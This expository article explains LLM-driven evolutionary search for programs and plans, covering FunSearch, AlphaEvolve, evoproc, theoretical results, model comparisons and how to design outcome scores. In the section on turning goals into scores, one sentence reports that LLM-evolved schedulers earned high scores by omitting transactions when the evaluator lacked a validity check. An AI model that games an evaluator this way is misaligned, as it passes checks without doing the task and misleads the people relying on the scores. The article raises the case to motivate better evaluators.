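# Evolutionary search for procedures with AI: how candidates are generated, scored and selected

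## What it means to evolve a procedure

Evolutionary search finds a procedure by repeatedly testing a collection of candidate procedures, scoring each one, and making new candidates from those that scored well. A procedure is any explicit set of steps or rules that produces a result when carried out, such as a computer program, a plan in words, or a rule set for software agents. Computer scientists have evolved programs since the 1980s. Since 2022, they have increasingly used large language models (neural networks trained on very large amounts of text and code) to write new versions, which has widened the range of procedures the method can handle.

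A programmer who sets up an evolutionary search writes a test for algorithms instead of writing the algorithm by hand, which would require knowing or working out how to do the job. John Koza, one of the founders of the field, asked in *Introduction to Genetic Programming* (2004) how computers could do what needs doing without anyone telling them exactly how. This approach is useful where checking an answer is much easier than finding one. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, describe such problems as easy to evaluate and hard to solve. For example, anyone can count the boxes that a packer used, but nobody knows a fast packing method that always uses the fewest.

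The test is usually itself a program, called the evaluator. Its author has to write it carefully because the search relies on it alone to judge candidates.

### The loop

Almost every system in the field runs some version of this:

```
population = initial procedures               # initialise
score every candidate in population           # evaluate
repeat:
    parents    = select(population)           # favour high fitness
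    children   = vary(parents)                # mutation or crossover
    score every child                         # evaluate
    population = replace(population, children)
until the budget is spent or the target is met    # stop
return the best candidate found
```

A candidate is one procedure together with its score, and the population is all the candidates the search holds at one time. *A Field Guide to Genetic Programming* (Poli, Langdon and McPhee, 2008) describes the classical version, in which the first population consists of random programs. Searches that use a language model more often begin with a single working program, which may perform poorly.

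Fitness is the number, or set of numbers, used to choose which candidates become parents. The evaluator computes it, typically by running the candidate and comparing its behaviour with some ideal, such as accurate prediction of a time series or good control of an industrial process. Selection is the choice of parents. It usually favours fitter candidates but seldom applies a strict cutoff, so a middling candidate keeps some chance of leaving offspring, since it may contain a useful piece that the current leader lacks.

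Mutation makes a child by changing one parent. If the parent computes sin(y − x), a mutation might turn the sine into a square root. Crossover makes a child from two or more parents, for instance by swapping y − x for an expression from another program. Replacement then determines which of the old and new candidates stay.

A run is one complete pass through this process, from its own random start. Two runs on the same problem can produce quite different results. Poli and colleagues say that the method can never guarantee results, but that its randomness can also help a search escape traps that would hold a deterministic method.

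### Six items and three rules

Suppose items of size 4, 4, 4, 6, 6 and 6 arrive in that order and have to go into bins of capacity 10. Each item must go into a bin as it arrives and stay there. Fitness is minus the number of bins used, so higher is better.

The starting procedure is first-fit, a standard rule that puts each item into the first open bin with room for it and opens a new bin if there is none. If `gap` is the space that would remain in a bin after the item goes in, first-fit uses the first open bin that meets the condition `gap >= 0`. Two children differ from it only in that condition. One has `False`, so it always opens a new bin. The other has `gap == 0 or gap >= 4`, so it skips any open bin where the item would leave a gap of 1 to 3.

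| Item | First-fit | Always open a new bin | Refuse gaps of 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | bin 1, 6 left | bin 1, 6 left | bin 1, 6 left |
| 4 | bin 1, 2 left | bin 2, 6 left | bin 2, 6 left |
| 4 | bin 2, 6 left | bin 3, 6 left | bin 3, 6 left |
| 6 | bin 2, full | bin 4, 4 left | bin 1, full |
| 6 | bin 3, 4 left | bin 5, 4 left | bin 2, full |
| 6 | bin 4, 4 left | bin 6, 4 left | bin 3, full |
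| Fitness | −4 | −6 | −3 |

First-fit goes wrong at the second item. It fills bin 1 to 8, leaving 2 units, which is too little space for any later item. The third rule doesn't put that item in bin 1, so a later 6 fills the bin exactly. The six sizes add up to 30, so no rule could use fewer than three bins. The third rule therefore becomes the next parent, and the next children will be variations on it, even though it can do worse than first-fit on other items.

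The loop alone does not account for where such a helpful edit comes from. Most edits to that line are useless. Changing `>=` to `<=` makes the rule put a second 6 into a bin that is already full, and the evaluator has to reject the result as invalid. Dropping a letter from `gap` stops the program from running.

### Genetic programming and its random edits

Genetic programming is the branch of evolutionary search that evolves computer programs. Koza (1994), in *Genetic programming as a means for programming computers by natural selection*, argued that many seemingly different problems in machine learning and artificial intelligence are all searches through a space of possible programs for a highly fit one. He bred populations of programs using survival of the fittest and crossover, and in one example recovered an economic equation from noisy data.

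Popular Science's *john koza has built invention machine* (2006) describes a run in which Koza's system used this approach to design a wide-field telescope eyepiece in 295 generations. The design got around an existing patent and, according to the magazine, outperformed the patented one. Romera-Paredes and colleagues note that earlier researchers had evolved bin-packing rules that matched first-fit and best-fit (put the item into the fullest bin that still has room for it), and that some rules with a memory of past items beat best-fit.

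However, these systems needed a lot of preparation. Mutating a program character by character allows far too many possible changes, as *Evolutionary Machine Learning and Games* (2023) points out, and nearly all of them break the program. Researchers therefore defined a small language for each problem, with its own functions, variables and control structures, in which a random change had a reasonable chance of producing a program that ran. Designing the language took expertise, and its design limited what the search could find.

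Even inside such a language, edits were blind. *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) describes the classical operators as recombining and mutating code without knowledge of what it computes. *Evolution through Large Models* (Lehman, Jain and colleagues, 2022) contrasts this with neural networks, where a small enough change to the weights alters the behaviour by a small and fairly predictable amount. Code has no equivalent, because altering one symbol can change everything the program does. Many improvements also need several alterations at once, each worthless without the others.

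Lehman and colleagues tested how well different operators make several linked edits in one step. They took 4-Parity, a short function that adds four input bits and returns the remainder after division by two, and planted up to five bugs in it: four misnamed variables and a wrong divisor. An operator had to repair every bug in a single step. The success rate of ordinary genetic-programming mutation fell exponentially with the number of bugs, and with five bugs it produced no correct program in 100,000 trials. If a random edit had a one in ten chance of repairing each bug independently, it would repair all five one time in 100,000. A small language model trained on code changes could fix all five in one step. Because parity is textbook code, the experiment is better evidence that the model can make linked edits than that it can invent anything.

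### Evolution through Large Models

The model in that experiment was a diff model, the central part of a method that Lehman and colleagues named Evolution through Large Models (ELM). A diff records one change to a file, and programmers on code-sharing sites such as GitHub store it with a short message about its purpose. The diff model had learned from many such records to predict the change from the file and the message. ELM used this model as its mutation operator. At each step, the search picked one of three fixed messages at random, such as a request for a small change to a named function, and the model wrote a change to match.

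To test whether this worked beyond familiar code, they used Sodarace, a simulated world of two-dimensional robots built from point masses and oscillating springs. The model had seen no Sodarace programs in training. Each candidate was a Python program that described a robot, and its fitness was how far the robot travelled over flat ground in a fixed time. The search sorted robots by height, width and mass into a grid of 1,728 cells and kept the best one in each cell, a scheme called MAP-Elites. Each run consisted of 1,024,000 evaluations and started from a single hand-written robot that barely functioned.

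Most starting robots led to a nearly full grid, and the search produced hundreds of thousands of working programs in total. Runs that began with a plain square were slower to reach the heavy robots, because building them required a loop or a nested function to join many squares together, which appeared late in some runs. Performance rose sharply when the researchers trained the model further on the changes that earlier runs had accepted.

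The idea spread quickly, helped by a side result of the parity experiment, in which general instruction-following models repaired the bugs better than the specially trained diff model did. Hemberg, Moskal and O'Reilly (2024), in *Evolving Code with A Large Language Model*, later described the whole of genetic programming in this form, with prompts to a language model in place of the hand-coded operators. The rest of the loop is still needed. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) reports that a language model that repeatedly mutates a program without selection can end up alternating between the same two versions.

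### FunSearch

FunSearch made the approach widely known. Romera-Paredes and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, published it in *Nature* in December 2023. The user supplies an `evaluate` function and, ideally, a program skeleton with one gap. The search evolves only the function that fills the gap. In each round, FunSearch draws two earlier versions of that function from its database, favouring high scorers, lists them in order of score and has a language model write the next version. The evaluator runs the new version and discards it if it crashes, exceeds its time limit or gives invalid output. Otherwise, FunSearch adds it to the database with its score. The language model was an ordinary code model with no extra training for the task, and each published result took about a million proposals. FunSearch maintains several separate subpopulations, or islands, to keep the search from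 settling on one idea too soon.

FunSearch's best-known result concerns cap sets. A cap set is a collection of vectors of length n, with entries 0, 1 or 2, in which no three sum to zero modulo 3. The problem is to find the largest one for a given n, and mathematicians know the answer only up to n = 6. The skeleton starts from an empty set and keeps adding the permitted vector with the highest priority, while FunSearch evolves the function that assigns the priorities. For n = 8, it found a cap set of 512 vectors, larger than any known before, though only four of 140 experiments reached that size.

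A related search shows the benefit of ending with a readable program. Mathematicians measure how fast the largest cap set grows with n by a single number, the capacity. One evolved program raised the best proven lower bound on the capacity from 2.2180 to 2.2184. When the researchers read the code, they noticed that it treated the coordinates in four symmetric groups of three. They then confined the search to symmetric constructions and reached 2.2202. The known upper bound is 2.756, so the exact value is still far from settled. Google DeepMind (2023) presented these results as the first discoveries made on open mathematical problems with a language model.

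For bin packing, the researchers started the search from best-fit and compared the number of bins used with a theoretical minimum. On OR1, the smallest of four standard test collections, the evolved rule used 5.30% more bins than the minimum, while best-fit used 5.81% more. On OR4, the largest, the figures were 2.47% and 4.94%, although the search had trained only on instances of the OR1 size. Several of the evolved rules place an item in a nearly full bin only if the fit is very tight, and otherwise choose a bin that will still have a useful amount of room. This strategy is a refinement of the three-bin rule in the example above.

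First-fit and best-fit are weak baselines, and the half-point gain on OR1 was far from the limit. Peng and colleagues reduced the average excess there to between 2.9% and 4.1%, depending on the language model, by letting the model run its own experiments between evaluations. By then the method had also expanded beyond single functions. According to a University of Virginia lecture on coding agents, the evolved part of a program is 10 to 20 lines long in FunSearch and hundreds of lines long in AlphaEvolve, its 2025 successor from Google DeepMind.

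### What a task must allow

Romera-Paredes and colleagues say FunSearch suits problems that have an efficient evaluator, a score that measures how much a candidate improves, and a skeleton with a separable part to evolve. Only the skeleton requirement is specific to FunSearch. Evolutionary search in general needs candidates that people can write down, test efficiently and compare.

The form in which a candidate is written matters, even for code. Lehman and colleagues found that their model made more useful changes when the robot program looked like everyday Python than when it filled in a raw data structure. Evolutionary search can't work on a skill that an expert has but no one has written down as steps.

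How fast a test must be depends on how many tests the search needs. FunSearch typically ran 150 evaluators in parallel. With that many evaluators, testing a million proposals would take about two hours if each test took a second, about three months if each took twenty minutes, and 18 years if each took a day. A search can need fewer tests if its proposals are better. Peng and colleagues, for example, evaluated only about 90 candidates in each of their bin-packing runs. Even so, a test that takes weeks and involves real people is hard to fit into such a search.

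Comparison fails when too many candidates receive the same score. A mathematical proof is either valid or invalid, and if every failed attempt scores zero, selection cannot favor those that came close. Romera-Paredes and colleagues put theorem proving outside the scope of FunSearch for this reason. The logic problem MAX-SAT is within scope because the evaluator can count how many conditions a candidate satisfies. The six-item example has a milder form of the same problem. Best-fit and first-fit both use four bins on it, so they receive the same score, but over the whole of OR1 best-fit scores 5.81% and first-fit 6.42%.

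## How a language model generates and changes candidates

A search usually gets a new candidate by sending the language model a single request that contains one or more existing candidates. The quality of the new candidate depends on the model, what the request contains and how much of an existing candidate the model may change.

### One proposal in AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, the successor to FunSearch, makes a convenient example because Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, print the prompt and the reply for one shortened proposal. The candidate in their example is a program that trains a neural network to classify images. The proposal goes through five steps:

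1. The program database supplies a parent, which is the program to improve, and some other programs that scored well earlier.
2. Ordinary code builds the prompt. It contains an earlier program with an accuracy of 79.6%, the parent with an accuracy of 86.2%, the rules for writing an edit, and a request for a new idea to improve the code.
3. The model replies with a short explanation and two edits. According to the explanation, the parent's network has only three residual blocks (groups of layers), so a larger network could learn more. One edit raises the number of blocks to six. The other replaces the Adam optimizer with AdamW, a variant that keeps the network's weights small.
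4. Ordinary code finds the lines that each edit quotes from the parent and puts the new lines in their place. The result is a complete child program.
5. The evaluator runs the child, and the database stores it with its scores.

The child can then appear in later prompts, as a parent or as one of the other programs. Many proposals are in progress at once. Most come from Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast model. Gemini 2.0 Pro, which is slower but more capable, occasionally supplies a better one.

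FunSearch's prompts contained little besides earlier solutions. In AlphaEvolve, the user can add equations, written instructions or whole research papers to the prompt. The user can also list alternative wordings, and the system picks among them at random to vary the prompts. The model can also write instructions for its own future prompts, and these instructions evolve in a separate database. Novikov and colleagues say that AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of proposals, whereas FunSearch needed millions.

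### Marked blocks, small edits and rewrites

The user decides which parts of a program the search may change by putting a comment before and after each one. The rest of the code is a fixed skeleton that connects the evolving parts to the evaluator. For the bin-packing example in the previous section, the marked block could look like this:

```
# EVOLVE-BLOCK-START
def allowed(gap):
    return gap >= 0
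# EVOLVE-BLOCK-END
```

An edit consists of the exact text to find and the text to put there instead:

```
find:      return gap >= 0
replace:   return gap == 0 or gap >= 4
```

The initial code inside a block has to be complete, but it can be as crude as a function that returns a constant. A file can have several blocks, and one reply can edit all of them, so the model can make changes that depend on each other, such as adding a setting that two functions share. FunSearch can't make such changes because it evolves only a single function.

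Editing selected lines suits long files. The model doesn't have to reproduce hundreds of lines to change three, and it can't damage the lines it leaves out. But if an edit misquotes the original code, it can't be applied because the quoted text doesn't match anything in the file. For very short code, or when a fresh start makes more sense, the user can have the model rewrite the entire block.

Small edits can add up to a large change. In one search, AlphaEvolve started with a standard program for finding ways to multiply matrices with fewer multiplications of individual numbers. Over 15 mutations, it changed the optimizer, the starting values, the loss function (the error that the program minimizes) and the range of settings to try. One addition penalizes values far from a whole or half number, because the evaluator rounds every value to one of these before checking the answer. Searches of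 this kind found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method known since 1969.

The user also has to decide what to evolve. To find a good arrangement of points, for example, the search could evolve a list of coordinates, a function that constructs the arrangement, or a program that looks for one within a time limit. For many of their mathematical problems, Novikov and colleagues evolved search programs. Each candidate received the best arrangement so far and had, for instance, 1,000 seconds to improve it. The researchers suspect that construction functions work better for symmetrical solutions, which a short program can describe, and that search programs work better for irregular ones.

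To find out which parts of AlphaEvolve matter, they removed one at a time and ran the search again, a procedure called ablation. On matrix multiplication they tried five reduced versions:

- one that always sent the model the initial program, so that nothing evolved
- one with no added context about the problem in the prompt
- one without the evolving instructions
- one that could change only the loss function
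- one that used only a small model

They tested only the first two on a second problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one. The full system did best on both problems. The version without evolution shows most directly why a search needs a population, because it could never build one edit on another. The evidence is limited, however, because they ran each version only three times, the results appear only as curves, and neither problem resembles the engineering tasks Google has also used AlphaEvolve for.

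### The same step for a plan in words

evoproc, an open-source Python library, applies the same idea to plans written in ordinary language. It stores each plan in JSON, a text format for structured data, as a list of steps with named inputs and outputs. Suppose a baker makes 60 rolls, sells a third of them in the morning and then half of the rest in the afternoon. A plan for working out how many are left could look like this:

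| Step | Inputs | Instruction | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `problem_text` | Find the number of rolls and the two fractions sold | `rolls_made`, `morning_share`, `afternoon_share` |
| 2 | `rolls_made`, `morning_share` | Work out how many rolls are left at noon | `noon_rolls` |
| 3 | `noon_rolls`, `afternoon_share` | Take away the afternoon's share of these rolls | `final_answer` |

The first step may read only the problem text. Later steps may read anything an earlier step produced, and the last step must output only `final_answer`. These rules let a short program catch some broken plans without running them, such as a plan with a step that needs a value no earlier step produces.

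For crossover, the library gives the model two complete parents and prompts it to write one plan that reuses their best steps, removes duplicates and uses consistent variable names. Joining the first half of one parent to the second half of the other would be simpler, but the second half would often need values that the first half doesn't produce. The prompt also includes a fixed hint to prefer parent A's fact extraction and parent B's reasoning. The code selects each parent in a separate random draw based on fitness, so A doesn't necessarily have the better extraction.

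A mutation is a single small edit. The code picks one of seven suggestions at random, such as splitting a broad step in two, removing an unused output or adding a check, and includes it in the prompt. It then has the model repair any faults in the result, renumbers the steps and validates the plan. If the plan still has a fatal error, the code tries once more, and if that also fails, it keeps the original. In crossover, the merged plan is also repaired, but it enters the population even if a fatal error remains, and only a low score can remove it.

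Neither of evoproc's prompts includes the parents' scores. The code uses fitness to choose parents, carry the best plans over unchanged and pick the final plan, but the model never receives it. AlphaEvolve's prompts do include scores, so the model can compare a program that reached 79.6% with one that reached 86.2% and look for the reason for the difference.

The default fitness in evoproc measures only whether a plan is well formed. If step 2 in the table calculated how many rolls were sold by noon, the plan would give 10 instead of the correct 20. All the names and connections would still be valid, so a structural check would not lower its score. To score plans by their answers, the user must supply a format for the final answer, a function that carries out the steps and a function that grades the result. If any of these is missing, the library scores structure instead. Even with all three,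 the mutation step still discards edits that lower the structural score, because the code sets up that comparison before the run begins. The search can therefore lose an edit that improves the answers but lowers the structural score.

### How guided edits differ from random ones

A random mutation takes almost no computation, so a classical search can make millions of them and discard nearly all. A request to a language model takes far more, but the model can use the purpose of the code or plan to propose improvements. In *Genetic Algorithms with Optimization Guided Operators*, Brandenberger, Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026) worked out mathematically how much a search can gain from this difference. Their mathematical model has three operations: generating a candidate from nothing, mutating one candidate, and recombining several, which is their term for crossover. Each operation uses part of a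 total budget n, and they ask what expected score the best possible strategy can reach within that budget.

In their simplest setting, a candidate is just a number, and its score is that same number. Generation draws a number from the standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Mutation turns a parent x into

μx + σZ

where Z is a new random draw from the same distribution and σ sets the amount of noise. The important quantity is μ, the fraction of the parent's score that survives on average. Recombination turns parents x and y into λ₁x + λ₂y plus noise, so λ₁ + λ₂ has the same role there as μ has in mutation.

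If μ and λ₁ + λ₂ are both below 1, children are on average worse than good parents, and the search depends on lucky draws. The higher it climbs, the more luck it needs. The best score then grows only as

√(2 log n) / α

where α is the smallest of 1, (1 − μ)/σ and the corresponding fraction for recombination. With α = 1, this comes to about 3.7 for a budget of 1,000 and 5.3 for a budget of 1,000,000, so a thousand times the effort buys very little. If the larger of μ and λ₁ + λ₂ is exactly 1, a child is on average as good as its parents, and the search can keep the lucky ones and build on them. The best score then grows in proportion to n. Above 1, it grows exponentially.

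So a small difference in the average effect of an edit can matter more than a very large difference in the number of edits. But the setting favors guided search, because scores have no upper limit and an edit to an excellent candidate is as likely to help as an edit to a poor one. Real programs become harder to improve as they get better, so exponential growth could last only a while.

Brandenberger and colleagues construct a problem and prove that any strategy that comes within 10% of the best achievable score must, at least half the time, make substantial use of generation, mutation and recombination. Generation occasionally supplies a rare starting point, recombination moves from there to the right place on a line, and mutation climbs from the line to the peak. Because they designed the problem to require all three operations, the result shows that a search can need them all but gives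 little evidence of how often this happens.

The theorem about population size uses a puzzle in which the search must find a secret string of n bits. Every candidate is an equation that the string satisfies, and recombination adds two equations to make a third. If the search can hold only w candidates, the number of steps it needs grows as w + 2^(n − w). For a string of 20 bits, the formula gives 21 with room for 20 candidates and 1,034 with room for 10. A search that keeps too few different candidates can become impractically slow. However, a language model usually has more information to guide it than the search in this puzzle, where recombination is fixed arithmetic that uses no knowledge of the problem and every candidate except the exact answer scores zero.

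### Which models make good optimizers

Researchers can measure whether a real model's edits tend to improve on their parents. In *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the same evolutionary search with 15 language models on eight tasks: two versions each of route planning, prompt writing, equation discovery and bin packing. For each task, every model started from the same population and produced 10 candidates in each of 30 generations. Each model ran each task twice, which gave 72,000 candidates in total.

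Models that solved a task well without search also tended to score higher after search, but models with nearly the same initial ability often ended with very different scores. DeepSeek-V3 scored best in the first generation but didn't make the largest gains. Zhang and colleagues call each new best score in a run a breakthrough. The frequency of breakthroughs explained about twice as much of the variation in final results as initial ability did. Some of that is true almost by definition, since a run can reach a high score only by setting new bests.

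Their analysis of individual edits avoids part of this problem. It compares each child with its parents and measures how often the child is strictly better, which they call the local refinement rate. A model's initial ability and the size of its edits together explained 20% of the variation in final results. Adding the refinement rate raised this to 37%, and neither of the other two factors then had a statistically significant effect. Larger edits had been associated with worse final results, apparently because they improve on the parent less often.

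Novelty, or how different a candidate is from everything before it, didn't predict the final result. Novel candidates helped when the population was already concentrated in one promising region, but did little when the population was scattered. In a search for a route through 60 cities, for example, Mistral-7B-Instruct kept producing unfamiliar routes but improved little, while Gemini-1.5-Pro narrowed its search and kept improving.

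These are correlations, so Zhang and colleagues also ran an experiment. They paired a model that refined well with one of similar initial ability that refined poorly, and let the weaker refiner write a growing share of the candidates. Results worsened steadily on route planning and bin packing, and less consistently on prompt writing. They acknowledge that the two models may differ in other ways too.

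All 15 models date from 2025 or earlier, so ranking them is of little use now. Strong models are usually better, but general ability is an imperfect guide to how well a model revises its own earlier work, so it makes sense to test a model inside the search before choosing it. Some mid-sized models, including Mistral-24B-Instruct, gave large improvements for little money. This is consistent with AlphaEvolve's ablation, in which a small model alone did worse than the mix of small and large models.

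### Starting from a better population

Even a model that refines candidates well needs good ones to start from. Sakarvadia, Ciccone and Raffel (2026), in *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery*, built 12 search programs by combining four ways of asking for a mutation with three ways of choosing parents. They ran these on five tasks, including cloud data transfer, job scheduling and packing circles into a square, with a fixed budget of tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) for each task. No single design was best on every task. The runs that ended well tended to be those whose first 15 candidates already scored well.

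They then tried to produce that good start on purpose. Their method first uses part of the budget to make many revisions of the same initial program, with no feedback between them. When the revisions stop improving, it keeps up to 15 of the best, leaving out near-copies, and starts the ordinary search from those. Averaged over the 12 designs, this beat using the entire budget on either stage alone on all five tasks. Starting three established systems, ShinkaEvolve, OpenEvolve and optimize_anything, from the single best early candidate also raised their final scores by 2% to 21% at the same total budget.

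The early correlation alone would be weak evidence, because a design that happens to suit the task could produce both an easy start and a good finish. The improvement after deliberate initialization is stronger evidence. However, Sakarvadia and colleagues tested the established systems on the same tasks they had used to decide how large to make the first stage, so the gain on a new task could be smaller.

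### Feedback on each component

As programs grow, a single score becomes less informative. If a child changes two functions and a constant and scores 3% higher, the model has to read both programs to guess what helped. *Component-Aware Feedback for Self-Evolving Programs* (Lin, Nian and Fang, 2026) uses ordinary code, rather than the model, to record which functions and constants differ between parent and child after each test, and how every measurement changed. The next prompts include the ten most recent entries. When progress stalls, the prompt for a new strategy compares candidates with the original program, so that a series of edits can look worthwhile even if the last one failed.

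They added this record to AdaEvolve, an existing system that adjusts its search settings as it runs, and changed nothing else. The task was to evolve programs that find documents and rank them by relevance. They used 12 datasets, with three runs of 100 proposals on each, and one open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, throughout. They scored the programs with nDCG@10, which rates the ranking of the top ten results from 0 to 1. On queries that the search hadn't used, the original program averaged 0.257, AdaEvolve reached 0.323, and the version with the record reached 0.346. It beat AdaEvolve on nine of the 12 datasets. On ten, it matched AdaEvolve's final search score after a median of 31 of the 100 proposals.

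The better programs also used more tokens, at 71,800 per query against 53,700. The fitness did not penalize this, so edits that raised accuracy through more computation counted purely as improvements. When Lin and colleagues included token use in the fitness, their version used 11% fewer tokens than AdaEvolve and was slightly more accurate, at 0.305 against 0.296.

An ablation on three of the datasets separates the effects of the two kinds of information in the record. AdaEvolve averaged 0.358 on these datasets. Giving the model several measurements instead of one score raised the average to 0.382, and also linking the measurements to the changed components raised it to 0.403. On the biology dataset, however, the version without the links scored higher. When a single edit changes several components, the record links the result to the whole group, so it doesn't show which change was responsible.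 The new version and AdaEvolve tied on circle packing, where there is only one measurement to report.

### Agents that run their own experiments

In all of these systems, the model learns how a program behaves only from the official evaluation. AgenticEvolve, which Peng and colleagues used to improve on FunSearch's bin-packing rule, also lets the model run its own tests. Each of its three islands has a persistent agent, a language model that continues one long conversation and can use tools. The agent edits a program, writes test scripts, runs up to ten of them and then submits the program for official scoring. It can't see the evaluator's test cases, but the task description includes instructions for generating similar ones.

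One agent's first submission shows what the experiments can contribute. It began with best-fit and generated 400 sequences of items, with sizes from 20 to 100 and bins of capacity 150. A gap of less than 20 is useless, because no item fits it, and such gaps made up 58% of the wasted space. The agent then estimated U(L), the amount of space that a bin with L units free will have wasted by the end. Below 20, U(L) is simply L. Above 20, it is between about 7 and 11, because later items usually fill most of the gap. Putting an item of size s into the bin changes the expected waste from U(L) to U(L − s), so the new rule picks the bin with the largest value of

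U(L) − U(L − s)

If U is 9 for every gap above 20, an item that fills a bin exactly scores 9, one that leaves a gap of 30 scores 0, and one that leaves a gap of 10 scores −1. The rule favors exact fits and penalizes small, useless gaps, much like the three-bin rule in the six-item example, but the agent derived this one from measurements. After some tuning on the agent's own sequences, the official score improved in a single submission from 6.55% to 5.39% more bins than the theoretical minimum.

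Peng and colleagues tested whether the experiments were responsible for such gains by running an otherwise identical system without them. They also ran OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve in which the model writes each candidate in one request. They ran each system five times with each of three models. The table gives the average excess over the minimum number of bins on the hidden test cases and the cost of a run.

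| Model | AgenticEvolve | Same, without experiments | OpenEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 3.42% ($1.08) | 5.54% ($0.42) | 5.74% ($3.06) |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 4.46% ($4.48) | 6.30% ($0.56) | 5.54% ($0.69) |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 3.70% ($3.69) | 5.98% ($0.34) | 6.13% ($1.10) |

AgenticEvolve also had the best average with every model on a second task, scheduling jobs in a workshop. Nine of its 12 advantages over the other two systems were statistically significant. The version without experiments didn't differ significantly from OpenEvolve on either task, although it also kept all its earlier attempts in a long conversation. The gain therefore seems to come from the experiments rather than the longer memory, though five runs per group could be too few to detect a modest effect of memory.

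The experiments also helped with equations. On 12 problems where the task was to find the formula behind a set of data, AgenticEvolve recovered the correct structure in 11 and the version without experiments in six, with one run per problem. AgenticEvolve needed 316 official evaluations in total, and the other version needed 3,988. The agents had the training data for these problems, so they could check a formula almost as well as the evaluator could. In bin packing, they depended on a description of how the test cases arise. An agent with neither training data nor such a description would have much less to experiment on.

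## Scoring a procedure by its outcomes

A search relies on its evaluator's scores to choose which candidates to build on, however those candidates were written. An outcome score is a fitness value based on what happened when a candidate ran, such as how long the job took, how much it cost or how many errors occurred. Someone has to turn the goal into that number. In AlphaEvolve, the user does this by writing a function that returns scores for every candidate, according to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026).

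### From a goal to a number

Scheduling database transactions makes a good example. A transaction is a group of reads and writes that belong together, such as a payment that lowers one balance and raises another. If two transactions need the same record, one may have to wait for the other, so the total time depends on the order in which the database runs them. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let the Barbarians In*, used this as one of ten test problems for evolutionary search on computer systems. Turning the goal into a score takes five steps:

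1. Choose the outcome. A database should finish as many transactions per second as possible. For a fixed set of transactions, that means keeping the makespan short. The makespan is the time until the last transaction finishes.
2. Choose the test cases. Cheng and colleagues used five standard workloads with 500 transactions each.
3. Run the candidate. A simulator carries out the schedule and counts one unit of time for every read or write.
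4. Check validity. A schedule has to include every transaction exactly once. In later experiments whose evaluator lacked this check, some programs scored well by leaving transactions out.
5. Combine the results. The evaluator adds up the makespans from the separate workloads and converts the total to a score.

Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion*, give the formula for the conversion:

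score = 1,000,000 / (1 + makespan)

A makespan of 227 scores 4,386, and a makespan of 200 scores 4,975. Dividing by the makespan gives shorter makespans higher scores. Adding 1 prevents division by zero, and the factor of a million only makes the scores easier to read.

The formula also rewards the same saving more when the makespan is already short. Cutting the makespan from 227 to 200 adds 589 points, but cutting it from 400 to 373, which also saves 27 units, adds only 180. This doesn't affect a search that selects candidates by rank, but a search that picks parents in proportion to their scores will favor the best candidates more strongly as their makespans get shorter.

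Percentages are easy to misread for the same reason. Cheng and colleagues say that their best evolved scheduler reduced makespan by 60% compared with the best published method when every read and write was known in advance. In their results, the published method scored 2,724.8, and the evolved schedulers averaged 4,238.6 with one of the two models they used. Under the formula, those scores correspond to makespans of about 366 and 235, a 36% reduction. The score rose by 56%, so the 60% figure probably describes the score rather than the makespan. When the reads and writes weren't known in advance, the search only matched the published method.

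The last step can change which candidate wins. Suppose scheduler A has makespans of 50 and 150 on two workloads, and scheduler B has 95 on both. If the evaluator adds the makespans first, B wins because its total is 190 against A's 200. If the evaluator scores each workload separately and averages the scores, A wins by 13,115 to 10,417 because the formula gives a very high score to its makespan of 50. Which method is better depends on whether the database's owner cares about total time or about doing extremely well on some workloads. A goal with several parts, such as speed and cost, also requires a decision about how to weigh them.

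A single total also doesn't show where a candidate did badly. Another of the ten problems is to run computing jobs cheaply on spot instances, which are discounted cloud machines that the provider can take back at any time. A policy is valid only if every job meets its deadline, and its score is the average cost saving over many recorded patterns of machine availability. Cheng and colleagues varied how much detail about these results the language model received as feedback. The search reduced costs by 7.7% when the model received only the overall cost, by 13.0% when it received details of the five worst cases, and by 10.2% when it received a full breakdown of every case. They think the full breakdown led the model to fit its policy too closely to particular cases.

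### Graded scores

Theorem proving is outside FunSearch's scope because every failed proof scores the same. Pass-or-fail scoring would slow the scheduling search in the same way. Suppose a scheduler passes only if its makespan is 200 or less, reaching 200 takes four improvements, and each proposal has a 1 in 20 chance of making the next one. With graded scores, the search can keep each improvement as it appears, so it needs about 80 proposals on average. With pass-or-fail scoring, the score doesn't change until all four improvements have been made, and a chain of four proposals has only a 1 in 160,000 chance of making them all.

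Cheng and colleagues recommend giving broken programs a low score or trying to repair them, instead of discarding them. In one search, a candidate exceeded the 600-second time limit. After an automatic repair, it ran in 2.6 seconds and became the best program of the run.

Grading helps only if the useful steps raise the score, and sometimes they don't at first. One of the problems was to spread the parts of a large language model evenly over many processors. The best program assigns the parts in a zigzag, from left to right and then from right to left. When this pattern first appeared in the search, it brought no gain, and sometimes it made the balance worse. It helped only after later candidates used it at several stages of the calculation. The final program took 1.51 milliseconds to rearrange the parts, compared with 19.5 milliseconds for an AI company's private version, and balanced the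 load equally well. A search that kept only its highest-scoring candidate could have lost the zigzag early on.

### Noisy outcomes

Many outcomes vary from one trial to the next even if the candidate doesn't change. The usual remedy is to run each candidate K times and average the results. If single trials have a standard deviation of σ, the variance of the sum of K independent trials is Kσ². Dividing the sum by K divides its variance by K², which leaves σ²/K. The typical error of the average, called the standard error, is therefore

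σ / √K

Halving the error takes four times as many trials. Suppose makespans vary with a standard deviation of 20, and one scheduler is truly 5 units faster than another. With K trials each, the standard error of the difference between their averages is √2 × 20 / √K. For one trial each, that is about 28, so choosing the scheduler with the lower average is only slightly better than guessing. Reducing the error to 2.5 takes 128 trials each. Testing both schedulers on the same workloads usually takes fewer, because a hard workload slows both.

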